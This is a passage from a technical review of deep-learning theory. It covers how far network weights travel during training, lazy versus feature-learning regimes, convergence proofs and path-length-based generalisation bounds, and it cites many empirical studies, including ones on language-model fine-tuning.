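Networks of this kind have no explicit factor of 1/√m, so under lazy training they should need to move less as they get wider. A constant displacement is therefore still more movement than lazy training would produce in very wide networks. Noise from small batches may explain some of the difference.

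Displacement grew with the number of training examples, n, typically between n^0.25 and n^0.4. With ten times as many examples, the networks therefore moved 1.8 to 2.5 times as far. The doubling in LeNet's output layer falls within this range, although that experiment measured relative displacement in a different network. The theoretical upper limit ‖r₀‖/α grows faster, by a factor of at least √10 ≈ 3.2 for the same increase in examples.

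Networks also moved farther when Nagarajan and Kolter replaced some of the labels with random ones, especially in large datasets. This is what a linear approximation would predict. Error along eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with small eigenvalues takes the most movement to remove, and random labels spread the error over all the eigenvectors. (Whether the distance travelled also predicts errors on new data is a separate question.)

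### The kernel changes in the first few epochs

The tangent kernel can change even when the parameters move only a short distance. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how the kernel changed as they trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used one minus the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices at two moments in training, which ignores changes in the kernel's overall size.

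The kernel changed fastest during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then continued to change at a slower, roughly constant rate. The pattern was the same when the learning rate was held constant, so cuts in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

To test whether these changes mattered, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. The linear model built at the random start made at least three times as many test errors as one built after three or four epochs. Linear models built somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, out of 200, performed as well as the fully trained network.

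Large steps were only part of the reason. Fort and colleagues also trained the original network at a very low learning rate, and it still beat its linear approximation if they switched during the first few epochs. If they switched later, the difference disappeared. So at ordinary widths, lazy training describes the start of training poorly, though it can describe later training with small steps well.

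### How far the weights turn

Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, studied the direction of a network's weights, treated as one long vector. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and saved a copy of the weights after each epoch. The cosine similarity between every pair of copies, including the random start, averaged 0.764. In a very wide, lazily trained network the average would be close to 1, because every copy would lie close to the starting vector.

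The average was much higher without momentum or without weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step.

| Momentum | Weight decay | Average cosine similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.764 | about 76% |
| No | Yes | 0.901 | 72.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.931 | 70.9% |
| No | No | 0.979 | 68.7% |

Momentum also took the weights farther from the start, but it did not straighten their path. The net changes over successive epochs soon formed obtuse angles with each other, so the path partly doubled back, and the angles were larger with momentum than without. For example, two changes of equal length at an angle of 120° move the weights no farther than one of them alone. Singh and colleagues connect the obtuse angles with oscillation at the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate, the angles became acute again.

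Cosine similarity also gives a lower bound on relative displacement. If the final weights make an acute angle φ with the starting weights, the displacement is at least sin φ times the starting norm, however long the final vector is. When Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the starting and final weights was about 0.3, so the weights moved by at least about 95% of their starting norm.

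Later movement mattered less for accuracy. By epoch 40 of 160, the cosine similarity between the current and final weights had risen to about 0.9. From then on, Singh and colleagues could train only the 1,376 parameters that rescale and shift signals inside the network, about 0.5% of the total, and still come within 2% of the 91.2% accuracy reached by training all the parameters. Training only those 1,376 parameters from the random start gave 54.8%.

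Larger language models turned less. In four models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the average similarity rose with size from 0.650 to 0.815. This doesn't show that the larger models were lazier, since very wide networks can keep nearly the same direction even while they learn new features.

### Twin runs that drift apart

In linear regression with small steps, two runs that start close together and use the same data never move further apart. Each step multiplies the difference between their weights by I − ηXᵀX, which cannot make that difference longer. One way to test whether a network behaves like a linear model is therefore to train it twice on the same data from nearby starting points and check whether the runs move apart.

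Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network during training, slightly perturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches in the same order. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the very start was enough to make the copies end at solutions with a barrier between them. Two solutions have a barrier between them if the loss at some point on the straight line joining them is higher than interpolating between their losses would give. The same kinds of perturbation had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the starting scale produced a barrier.

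The distance between the copies grew during training, but not exponentially, and it hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was one whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the early instability. Kwok and colleagues suggest that wider networks are more stable because their training is closer to the linear regime.

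Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, found that training runs with nearly identical starting weights separated exponentially, but only with large steps. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with 83 parameters to classify iris flowers. With a step size of 0.01, runs whose starting weights differed by at most 10⁻⁸ tended to drift apart slowly. With a step size of 1, many pairs separated exponentially at first, with the distance growing by an average factor of about 1.4 per step. This network was not overparameterised, since 120 examples with three outputs each give 360 equations for 83 unknowns.

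### Path length, for weights and for representations

Danovski and colleagues also measured the path length of each weight in a run with the smaller step size. They found that the total distance a weight travelled had a roughly linear relationship with its relative displacement, |w(T) − w(0)|/|w(0)|. No weight travelled far and ended close to where it began, so it is unlikely that some weights were wandering at random. This result doesn't give the usual ratio of path length to displacement, because they divided each displacement by the weight's starting size.

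*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* does report that ratio, but for the path of a hidden layer's representation of the data. Small networks learned to tell whether the number of positive values among a set of chosen inputs was odd or even, and training stopped when validation accuracy first reached 75%. The average ratio was 1.01 with one chosen input, 1.72 with two, 1.87 with three and 4.18 with four. In a similar experiment, the task was to tell whether the number of animal pictures in a group of CIFAR-10 images was odd or even, and the average ratio rose from 1.54 with one image to 8.13 with three.

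The training algorithm also affected the ratio. In another comparison at nearly equal accuracy, the ratio averaged 2.66 with Adam and 2.08 with stochastic gradient descent.

The ratio can be high even when the representation ends close to its starting point, because a small displacement also makes the ratio large. The corresponding ratio for the weights can be different, because the representation is a nonlinear function of the weights and can follow a winding path even when they move in a straight line.

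### Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned from a large body of data, so the path starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Two kinds are common for language models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually generates its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

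*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices.

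These figures count weights and don't measure displacement or path length. They also depend on the number format. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding hides much smaller changes to a weight of that size.

Other studies report different figures for how many weights change. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of weights had changed in every fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3-14B, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), which used 32-bit weights, found that fine-tuning left at most about one in 100,000 of the checked weights unchanged.

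The evidence that the changes are small is more consistent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), no weight moved more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix during reinforcement learning. This was true both when all 14 billion weights of one model could change and in a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The norm of a matrix is at least its standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries, so the relative displacement of every matrix was at most 1%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the weights of two Qwen2.5 models by about 0.14% in relative terms, and that supervised fine-tuning changed them substantially more.

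*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B moved a distance of 10.4 from its starting weights over 1,840 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Across a few hundred million weights, this is a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.0005 per weight. A run with a different random seed moved 10.5.

Models often go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *GRRR* (2026) compared the two stages in several such models and found that the supervised stage accounted for nearly all of the total displacement. The two stages also rotated the weight matrices in nearly perpendicular ways, so reinforcement learning did little to continue or reverse the earlier rotation.

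A matrix's singular vectors can rotate without changing its norm. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that the singular values of the attention matrices it examined barely changed during supervised or reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and that training mainly changed their singular vectors. Comparing only weight norms before and after training would therefore miss most of the movement.

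Reinforcement learning does not always move a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In the Qwen3-14B study, the total change from reinforcement learning was slightly smaller than from one version of supervised fine-tuning and about the same as from another. Mukherjee and colleagues think the training data matter more than the type of training. In their experiments, limiting how far the model's outputs could depart from the original model's had little effect, but updates were sparse when the model trained on text close to what it would already produce. This finding resembles the bound ‖r₀‖/α, in which less initial error means a shorter path, though the bound assumes squared loss and an exact fit.

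In one training run with an algorithm called PRIME, 72% of the weights never received an update and 20% ended with a different value. The remaining 8% received updates that cancelled out, so they had a positive path length but no displacement.

### Would a linear model predict the fine-tuned one?

A linear approximation can be inaccurate even when the relative displacement is 1% or less, because the Jacobian can change quickly along a short path.

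Some indirect evidence suggests that linear models might work for fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues linearised networks after epoch 30, when the networks were in effect already pretrained, and training the linear models from there matched full training. But the researchers used the same data before and after the switch, whereas fine-tuning usually introduces a new task.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that knowing which weights would change was largely enough to predict where fine-tuning would end. They repeated two reinforcement learning runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. At least 90% of all the weights ended within 10⁻⁵ of their values in the original run, and all of them ended within 10⁻⁴. This suggests that training follows a stable path, though agreement to within 10⁻⁴ is weak evidence of this for weights that moved less than that in the original run.

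Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest otherwise. Pretrained image classifiers were generally more stable than randomly initialised ones, but longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of BERT ended with the largest loss barriers between the original and perturbed copies. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. A linear model trained with squared loss or cross-entropy has a convex loss and so cannot have barriers, which means that fine-tuning was not linear, at least under these perturbations.

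### How well the theory matches the measurements

The theory correctly predicts how several factors affect the distance. In experiments that start from random weights, networks move farther when they have more examples to fit, when more of the labels are random, and when training drives the error lower. Making the networks wider generally does not increase the displacement, and it reduces the relative displacement.

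The bounds themselves have had a weaker test. A strong test would compare the measured path length with ‖r₀‖/α in the same run. The LeNet experiment recorded displacement and misfit, but not the singular values of the Jacobian or the path length. The straight lines it found are consistent with the theorem, but many curves would have been consistent with it too.

The evidence against the idea that networks stay near their starting point is strongest for ordinary image classifiers trained from random weights. Their kernels change quickly in the first few epochs, tiny perturbations at the start lead to different solutions, and at least one classifier moved a distance nearly equal to or greater than the norm of its starting weights. In fine-tuning, the relative displacement can be as small as the theory would suggest, but the usual explanation may not apply because the convergence theorems describe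 models that eventually fit their training data exactly. Qwen2.5-0.5B finished its supervised run with a loss of 1.00, so its path may have been short partly because training stopped long before an exact fit.

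## When do networks travel far, and can they still be shown to converge?

During training, the weights of ordinary image classifiers can move a distance about equal to their starting norm, well outside the region that the convergence proofs cover. Making the networks wider would not necessarily keep the weights inside that region. The distance depends on the scale of the model's output, and width keeps the path short only under conventions that tie this scale to the width in a particular way. Under other conventions, even an infinitely wide network changes its features during training, and proving convergence requires a different argument.

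### Lazy training comes from the scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model can train lazily, whatever its width. They multiply the output of a model f, which is zero at the starting weights, by a large constant c. To fit a label y, f then only has to reach y/c, so the weights need to move only about 1/c as far. They also divide the loss by c², which keeps the speed of training and the range of usable step sizes roughly the same for every c without changing the path of gradient flow.

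The first-exit condition, 4K‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀², leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying the output by c multiplies both K and σ₀ by c. It leaves ‖r₀‖ alone, because the starting outputs are still zero. The condition becomes

4K‖r₀‖ ≤ cσ₀²

which holds for a large enough c whenever σ₀ is positive. The bound on path length, 2‖r₀‖/σ₀, falls like 1/c. The width of the model does not appear anywhere.

The two-weight model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ shows the effect even though it has no hidden layer to widen. If it starts at (1, 0), where the output is 0, and the label is 1, the condition holds when c is at least 4.

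| Output scale c | Final weights | Displacement | Change in the tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.27, 0.79) | 0.83 | +124% |
| 10 | (1.005, 0.0995) | 0.10 | +2% |
| 100 | (1.00005, 0.01) | 0.01 | +0.02% |

The starting output has to be zero or small. From (2, 1) the scaled output starts at 2c, so the starting error grows with c. For large c the flow has to bring θ₁θ₂ almost to zero, and it ends near (1.73, 0), about 1.04 from the start, however large c is. In a real network, one can make the starting output zero by subtracting it from the model, or by creating hidden units in pairs that begin with equal input weights and opposite output weights.

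Chizat and colleagues prove that over any fixed training time the displacement is of order 1/c, while the weights of the model and of its linear approximation differ only by order 1/c². For squared loss, they give a rough test for lazy training. It occurs when

‖r₀‖ × ‖second derivative of the output‖ / ‖J‖²

is much less than 1. For a two-layer network of width m whose output has a factor a(m) in front, this quantity is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m a(m)) on average. If a(m) is 1/√m, both terms shrink as the width grows, and the network becomes lazy. If a(m) is 1/m, the second term stays of order 1.

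Larger starting weights can also make a network lazy. In a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^D, which is 1,024 for ten layers. If the starting output stays small, scaling up the weights has the same effect as a large c.

Lazy training does not guarantee a good fit when there are fewer parameters than constraints. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model then generally converges to a local minimum, and that weights farther from the start may give a lower loss. They saw this when training a network of 50 hidden units to imitate one with three, using fresh random inputs at every step. Training worked well when the starting weights were small, but stopped at a higher loss when they were large.

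### Lazy convolutional networks performed worse

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training could account for the success of image classifiers. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with output scales from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy fell substantially as the scale increased, then levelled off. At the large scales, nearly all the ReLU units were active on the same inputs after training as before, as one would expect of an almost linear model.

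In a second experiment, they widened two networks by a factor of 7 or 8 to give lazy training a better chance.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Older linear methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84% on the same test, so the lazy networks did badly even by the standards of linear models.

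Slow optimisation accounts for some of the gap. The lazy networks did not come close to fitting the training images, despite having more than enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a poorly conditioned Jacobian, which makes part of the error shrink very slowly. Another group's linearised network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, reached 77.4%, which is much better but still well below the standard networks.

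### Small starting weights lead to a different solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly what happens between lazy training and its opposite in a simple model:

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

All the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same size s, so the output starts at zero. The model is an ordinary linear regression with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but gradient flow acts on the weights instead of the coefficients. For one example with residual r,

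duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢ uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = +2r xᵢ vᵢ

Each weight therefore grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size. If s is large, a tiny percentage change in the weights is enough to fit the data, and the model stays close to its linear approximation. If s is small, some weights have to grow to many times their initial size. The weights on the largest features grow fastest, so the fitted model relies mostly on those features.

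Suppose the only example has features (1, 2) and label 1. The coefficients must satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, and the result depends on s.

| Starting size s | Learned coefficients | Displacement | Displacement ÷ starting norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.016 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.70 | 35 |

The solution in the top row, (0.2, 0.4), has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As s shrinks, the solution approaches (0, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for any number of examples and any s, if the flow fits the data, it finds the solution that minimises the sum of q(βᵢ/s²), where

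q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z this is about z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|, so the penalty changes gradually from one type to the other.

The small-start limit can be hard to reach. With features (1, 1.1), the weights on both features grow at nearly the same rate, and s has to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ before β₁ falls to 0.01. In general, a polynomially large s is enough to get close to the lazy solution, but getting close to the small-start limit can require an exponentially small s. Starting at exactly zero doesn't work, because the gradient there is zero.

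Woodworth and colleagues also give a case in which a small start is clearly better. If only k out of d features affect the label, a small start can find an accurate model from about k log d random examples, while lazy training needs on the order of d. To reach that model, the weights travel much farther relative to their starting norm than they do in lazy training.

### Scalings that keep features changing

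The mean-field scaling puts a factor of 1/m in front of a two-layer network with m hidden units, which makes each unit move a distance of order 1. Theorists usually multiply the step size by m to compensate for the smaller gradients. When m is large, the network can be described by the distribution of its units' weights instead of by each unit separately. As m goes to infinity, a partial differential equation describes how this distribution changes during training.

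Applying the same factor to every layer of a deep network makes the signal fade with each layer. A unit in the middle of the network adds up m random terms of size about 1/m, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1/√m. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that with more than four layers, both the features and the gradients vanish at infinite width.

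Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the maximal-update scaling to avoid this. It keeps the usual random weights in the hidden layers, makes the output weights smaller, and uses different step sizes in different layers. Chen and colleagues compare it with the neural tangent scaling, which leads to lazy training:

| Layer | Typical starting weight, neural tangent | Step size, neural tangent | Typical starting weight, maximal update | Step size, maximal update |
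|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Hidden | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m | 1 |
| Output | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

The entries give only the dependence on width. A two-layer network has no matrices between hidden layers, and the maximal-update and mean-field scalings agree for its input and output layers.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, point out that rescaling the network's output and adjusting the overall step size are enough to convert the neural tangent scaling into the maximal-update scaling. Chizat and colleagues' argument would predict this, because an output scale that shrinks with width cancels the effect that would otherwise make a wide network lazy.

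### A small change in the weights can be a large change in the features

Whether the weights of a wide network hardly move, as people often say, depends on how one measures the change. Small changes in the weights also do not imply small changes in the network's features, though people often infer one from the other.

Displacement measures a change to a weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, whereas the spectral norm measures the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The two can give very different answers because the changes that training makes are not random. For a single example, the gradient step for a hidden matrix is

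ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where h is the vector of signals entering the layer and g is the gradient with respect to the signals leaving it. This matrix has rank one, and it acts most strongly on the very input h that produced it. For a rank-one matrix, the two norms are equal.

Consider a 10,000 × 10,000 hidden matrix with random starting weights, and compare two changes with the same Frobenius norm.

| | Typical entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Effect on the layer's output for h |
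|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting matrix | 0.01 | 100 | about 2 | |
| Rank-one change along h | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | changes it by 100% |
| Random change | 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.02 | changes it by 1% |

Both changes have a relative displacement of 1%. The random change hardly affects the features, but the rank-one change alters the layer's output by an amount as large as the original output.

For a hidden matrix of width m, the maximal-update scaling produces changes like the one in the middle row. They are of order 1/√m in relative Frobenius norm and of order 1 in relative spectral norm. Under the neural tangent scaling, the corresponding orders are 1/m and 1/√m. The relative displacement of the hidden matrix therefore goes to zero under both scalings, but only under the neural tangent scaling do the features stop changing. (The input layer is different, because each unit has a fixed number of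 input weights. Under the maximal-update scaling, its relative change stays of order 1 in both norms.)

With more than one example, the gradient update no longer has rank one, but Yang and colleagues found that it stays close to low rank. They measured the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm for updates in networks with 300 units per layer. This ratio can be as high as 300, but it stayed below 10 even for large batches of CIFAR-10 images. When they trained networks of different widths, the change in the features and the relative spectral change of the weights stayed roughly constant across widths under the maximal-update scaling, but both fell as width increased under the neural tangent scaling.

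The same caution applies to the fine-tuned language models whose weight matrices moved by 1% or less, since their features may still have changed substantially. If a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix had the norms of a random one, a rank-one change of 1% in Frobenius norm would have a spectral norm about a third of the matrix's own.

### A short path need not be a lazy one

The first-exit argument only requires the smallest singular value of J to stay above half its starting value, so the tangent kernel can change. When the two-weight model starts at (2, 1), the condition holds, but the kernel falls by 28% during training.

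Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) proved in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* that gradient descent on both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth activation reaches zero loss with order n^(3/2) parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The proof keeps J within a constant factor of its starting size, and they chose the starting weights so that training might avoid the lazy regime. The weights must still stay inside a ball around their starting point, and the known results without this restriction are all weaker in some other way.

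### Infinitely many units

In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a global convergence result for two-layer networks under the mean-field scaling. The network's output is an average over its units, so it depends linearly on the distribution of their weights. A convex loss is therefore convex in that distribution, although it is not convex in the weights. Whenever the loss is above its minimum, adding more units of some kind would lower it. If the starting weights are diverse enough, the network always contains a few such units, and they grow during training.

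If the flow converges, the theorem guarantees that its limit is a global minimum, however far the units travel. But the theorem applies to infinitely many units, and it does not give a rate of convergence or a width at which a finite network would behave the same way.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for deep networks under the maximal-update scaling. They show that at every step of training, the features of the training examples in each layer are linearly independent, even if they have moved far from their starting values. The theorem requires a smooth activation such as tanh or SiLU, and inputs whose inner products are nonzero and differ in size, which is true of almost any continuous random data.

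Independence is useful because of the way the last layer learns. Each step changes its weights by

−η Σᵢ eᵢ hᵢ

where hᵢ is the last hidden layer's feature vector for example i, and eᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. If training has stopped, this sum is zero. Since the feature vectors are independent, every eᵢ must be zero, so the network has reached a global minimum.

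In their corollary, Chen and colleagues define convergence as the weights no longer changing after some finite time, which is stronger than approaching a limit, but they do not prove that training stops in this sense. Independence at every step means that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix is positive, but it may still approach zero. The short-path proofs use a fixed positive lower bound on this eigenvalue, which gives them a convergence rate and a maximum distance that the weights can travel.

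### About log n units, for nearly perpendicular inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove global convergence for a finite network that may travel far. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units with a factor of 1/m in front, and gradient flow trains both layers on squared loss. The number of units only has to be

m ≥ 4 log(n/δ)

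For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is 47 units. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss falls to zero exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n. The starting weights can be large or small.

This result requires a strong assumption about the data. For n inputs of unit length with labels of ±1, the matrix of inner products between different inputs must have a spectral norm below 1/√n. Random inputs satisfy this if they have more than about 4n² features, or four million for 1,000 examples. Each unit's output weight must also start at least as large as the norm of its input weights, which common initialisation schemes do not ensure.

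The three-part proof shows that the PL condition holds along the trajectory, without assuming that it holds in a ball around the start.

1. The loss keeps falling as long as every example has at least one active unit with an output weight that is not too small. Under gradient flow, the squared output weight of each unit minus the squared norm of its input weights never changes. If that difference starts out positive, the output weight can never shrink to zero.
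2. Suppose that an example has a positive label and that some unit with a positive output weight is active on it at the start. If all such units were about to switch off, the prediction would be zero or negative, and the gradient would push them back up. The other examples interfere too little to prevent this.
3. At the start, each unit has a probability of 1/4 of being active on a given example and having the right sign. The probability that some example has no such unit is at most n(3/4)^m, which is below δ for the width in the theorem.

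Dana and colleagues' experiments suggest that the restriction on the data is much stricter than necessary. With 100 features, networks with a number of units proportional to log n, where n is the number of examples, usually reached zero loss on up to about 2,900 examples and almost never did on more than 3,100. The estimate that n examples need 4n² features would allow only five examples. The largest number of examples the networks could fit grew in proportion to the number of features, but no proof covers that range yet.

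Some restriction is necessary, though. Dana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when inputs are highly correlated, small starting weights can all turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network then fails to fit the data.

### General architectures, but only a small gradient

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* covers far more of the networks people use, including transformers with several layers. It requires smooth activations, which rules out ReLU. It also requires one block near the output to have more hidden units than the number of examples times the number of outputs. The other layers can be narrow, but for 50,000 images in ten classes, that block needs more than 500,000 units.

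For almost every starting point and a suitable step size, the theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most some chosen ε. Until then, each step s multiplies the loss by at most

1 − η(1 − ηS/2) × 2λₛ/n

where S bounds how fast the gradient can change and λₛ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix at that step. The proof shows that λₛ is positive at every step, but not that it stays above any fixed value. The permitted step size may also shrink as ε does.

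A small gradient implies a small loss only if λₛ is not too small. The PL inequality gives

loss ≤ nε²/(2λₛ)

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05 if λₛ is 1. If λₛ is 0.0001, the bound is 500, which is too large to be useful.

A second theorem shows that every exact stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. According to the paper, the two theorems together do not imply that training almost always reaches a global minimum. Gradient descent can converge to a bad stationary point in the exceptional set without ever entering the set. The two-weight model does this when it starts at (1, −1), even though its kernel is positive at every finite time. That starting point lies on an exceptional line, but the theorem does not show that starting points with this outcome are always so rare in general networks.

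### Sound in one regime, a poor model of practice

The case for short-path theory is that none of these alternatives replaces it.

| Setting | Guarantee | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wide networks that stay near their start | Zero training loss, at a known rate | Large changes in the features |
| Two layers, infinite width | The limit is a global minimum, if there is one | A rate and a finite width |
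| Deep networks, infinite width | A global minimum, if the weights stop changing | Proof that they stop |
| Two layers, about log n ReLU units | Zero training loss, at a known rate | Ordinary, correlated data |
| General architectures with one wide block | A small gradient | A small loss |

Short-path theory applies to finite networks and quite general data. It guarantees that gradient descent reaches a solution and predicts which one. Chizat and colleagues do not dispute this in their criticism. They accept that networks with standard random weights become lazy as all their layers widen without limit, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

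*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that practical networks behave differently from the limit because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the theory allows. Both explanations fit the measurements, in which the kernel changes quickly early in training. The short-path theorems remain correct under either explanation, but they describe a different kind of training from the one most practitioners use.

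The CIFAR-10 experiment is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the idea that short paths explain why training works. The standard networks, which went beyond what the theory covers, fitted more than 99% of their training images. The lazy networks, which were much closer to the theory's assumptions, still misclassified about four in ten after training.

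## Does a short path make a network generalise?

The convergence results so far concern only the training examples. A network generalises if it also predicts well on new examples from the same source, and a short path seems to explain why it would. An overparameterised network can represent very many functions, many of which fit the training data but fail on new examples. If training always ends near its starting point, it can reach only the functions near that point. Such a small set is unlikely to contain a function that fits the data by luck, so a low training error should mean a low test error.

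Wider networks have more weights but do not move farther from their starting point during training. Nagarajan and Kolter proposed this as a reason why they do not generalise worse than narrower ones, but left open whether distance is enough to explain generalisation.

### How much noise can nearby functions fit?

Rademacher complexity measures the size of a set of functions by how well it can fit noise. Each of the n training inputs gets a random label of +1 or −1, and we find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with those labels. The complexity is this best agreement, averaged over all possible labels. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a term of order 1/√n, with high probability. This is called a uniform convergence bound because it holds for every function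 in the set at once.

For a lazy network the complexity is easy to calculate. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th prediction at the starting weights, and let εᵢ be the random labels. Moving the weights by at most B can raise the average agreement by at most

(B/n) ‖ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₙgₙ‖

The signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average. In the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, each gradient has a squared length of about ½, so the complexity is at most B/√(2n). If the network fits its training data exactly, its test loss is at most about B√(2/n), a bound that does not include the width.

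In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du, Hu, Li and Wang proved a version of this for the actual network, allowing for units that switch on or off. They start the weights small, so that the initial residual is almost exactly −y. The displacement is then at most √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y), apart from small errors, where H∞ is the infinite-width kernel matrix. Substituting this for B gives the main term of their bound on the test loss:

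√(2yᵀH∞⁻¹y/n)

The theorem requires the network's width to be polynomial in n and 1/λ₀. The formula depends only on the data, so one can evaluate it before training.

### Why random labels need a longer trip

Write λᵢ and vᵢ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H∞. Then

yᵀH∞⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ

so labels are expensive to fit when they lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Suppose that the inputs form two equal clusters. Any two inputs in the same cluster are 10° apart, and inputs in different clusters are perpendicular. The true label is +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other.

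H∞ then has one large eigenvalue for each cluster, which grows with the number of inputs in the cluster. Its eigenvector assigns the same value to every input in the cluster, as the true labels do. All the other eigenvalues are 0.035, and their eigenvectors describe differences between inputs in the same cluster. Random labels lie mostly along these eigenvectors.

| Examples n | Displacement, true labels | Displacement, random labels | Main term of the bound, true labels | Main term, random labels |
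|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.04 | 7.7 | 1.44 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.07 | 53 | 0.29 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 | 169 | 0.09 | 7.6 |

(The figures for random labels are root-mean-square values.)

With the true labels, all the examples in a cluster require the same change in the weights, so adding examples hardly affects how far the weights move from their starting point. With random labels, the network has to separate inputs that are almost alike. Even one wrong label among 1,000 raises the displacement from 2.07 to 10.9.

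For random labels, a bound above 1 is correct, since no method can predict them. The average of yᵀH∞⁻¹y over random labels is the sum of the 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H∞. This sum is at least 2n because the eigenvalues average ½, so the mean square of the bound is at least 4 for any inputs.

Arora and colleagues also found kinds of labels for which √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) stays small on any dataset. If the label is a linear function β · x with ‖β‖ = 1, this quantity is at most 3, so the main term of the bound is at most 0.13 for 1,000 examples. Labels that are even powers of β · x have similar guarantees. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, the true labels lay mainly along the top eigenvectors of H∞, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the main term of the bound rose along with the test error.

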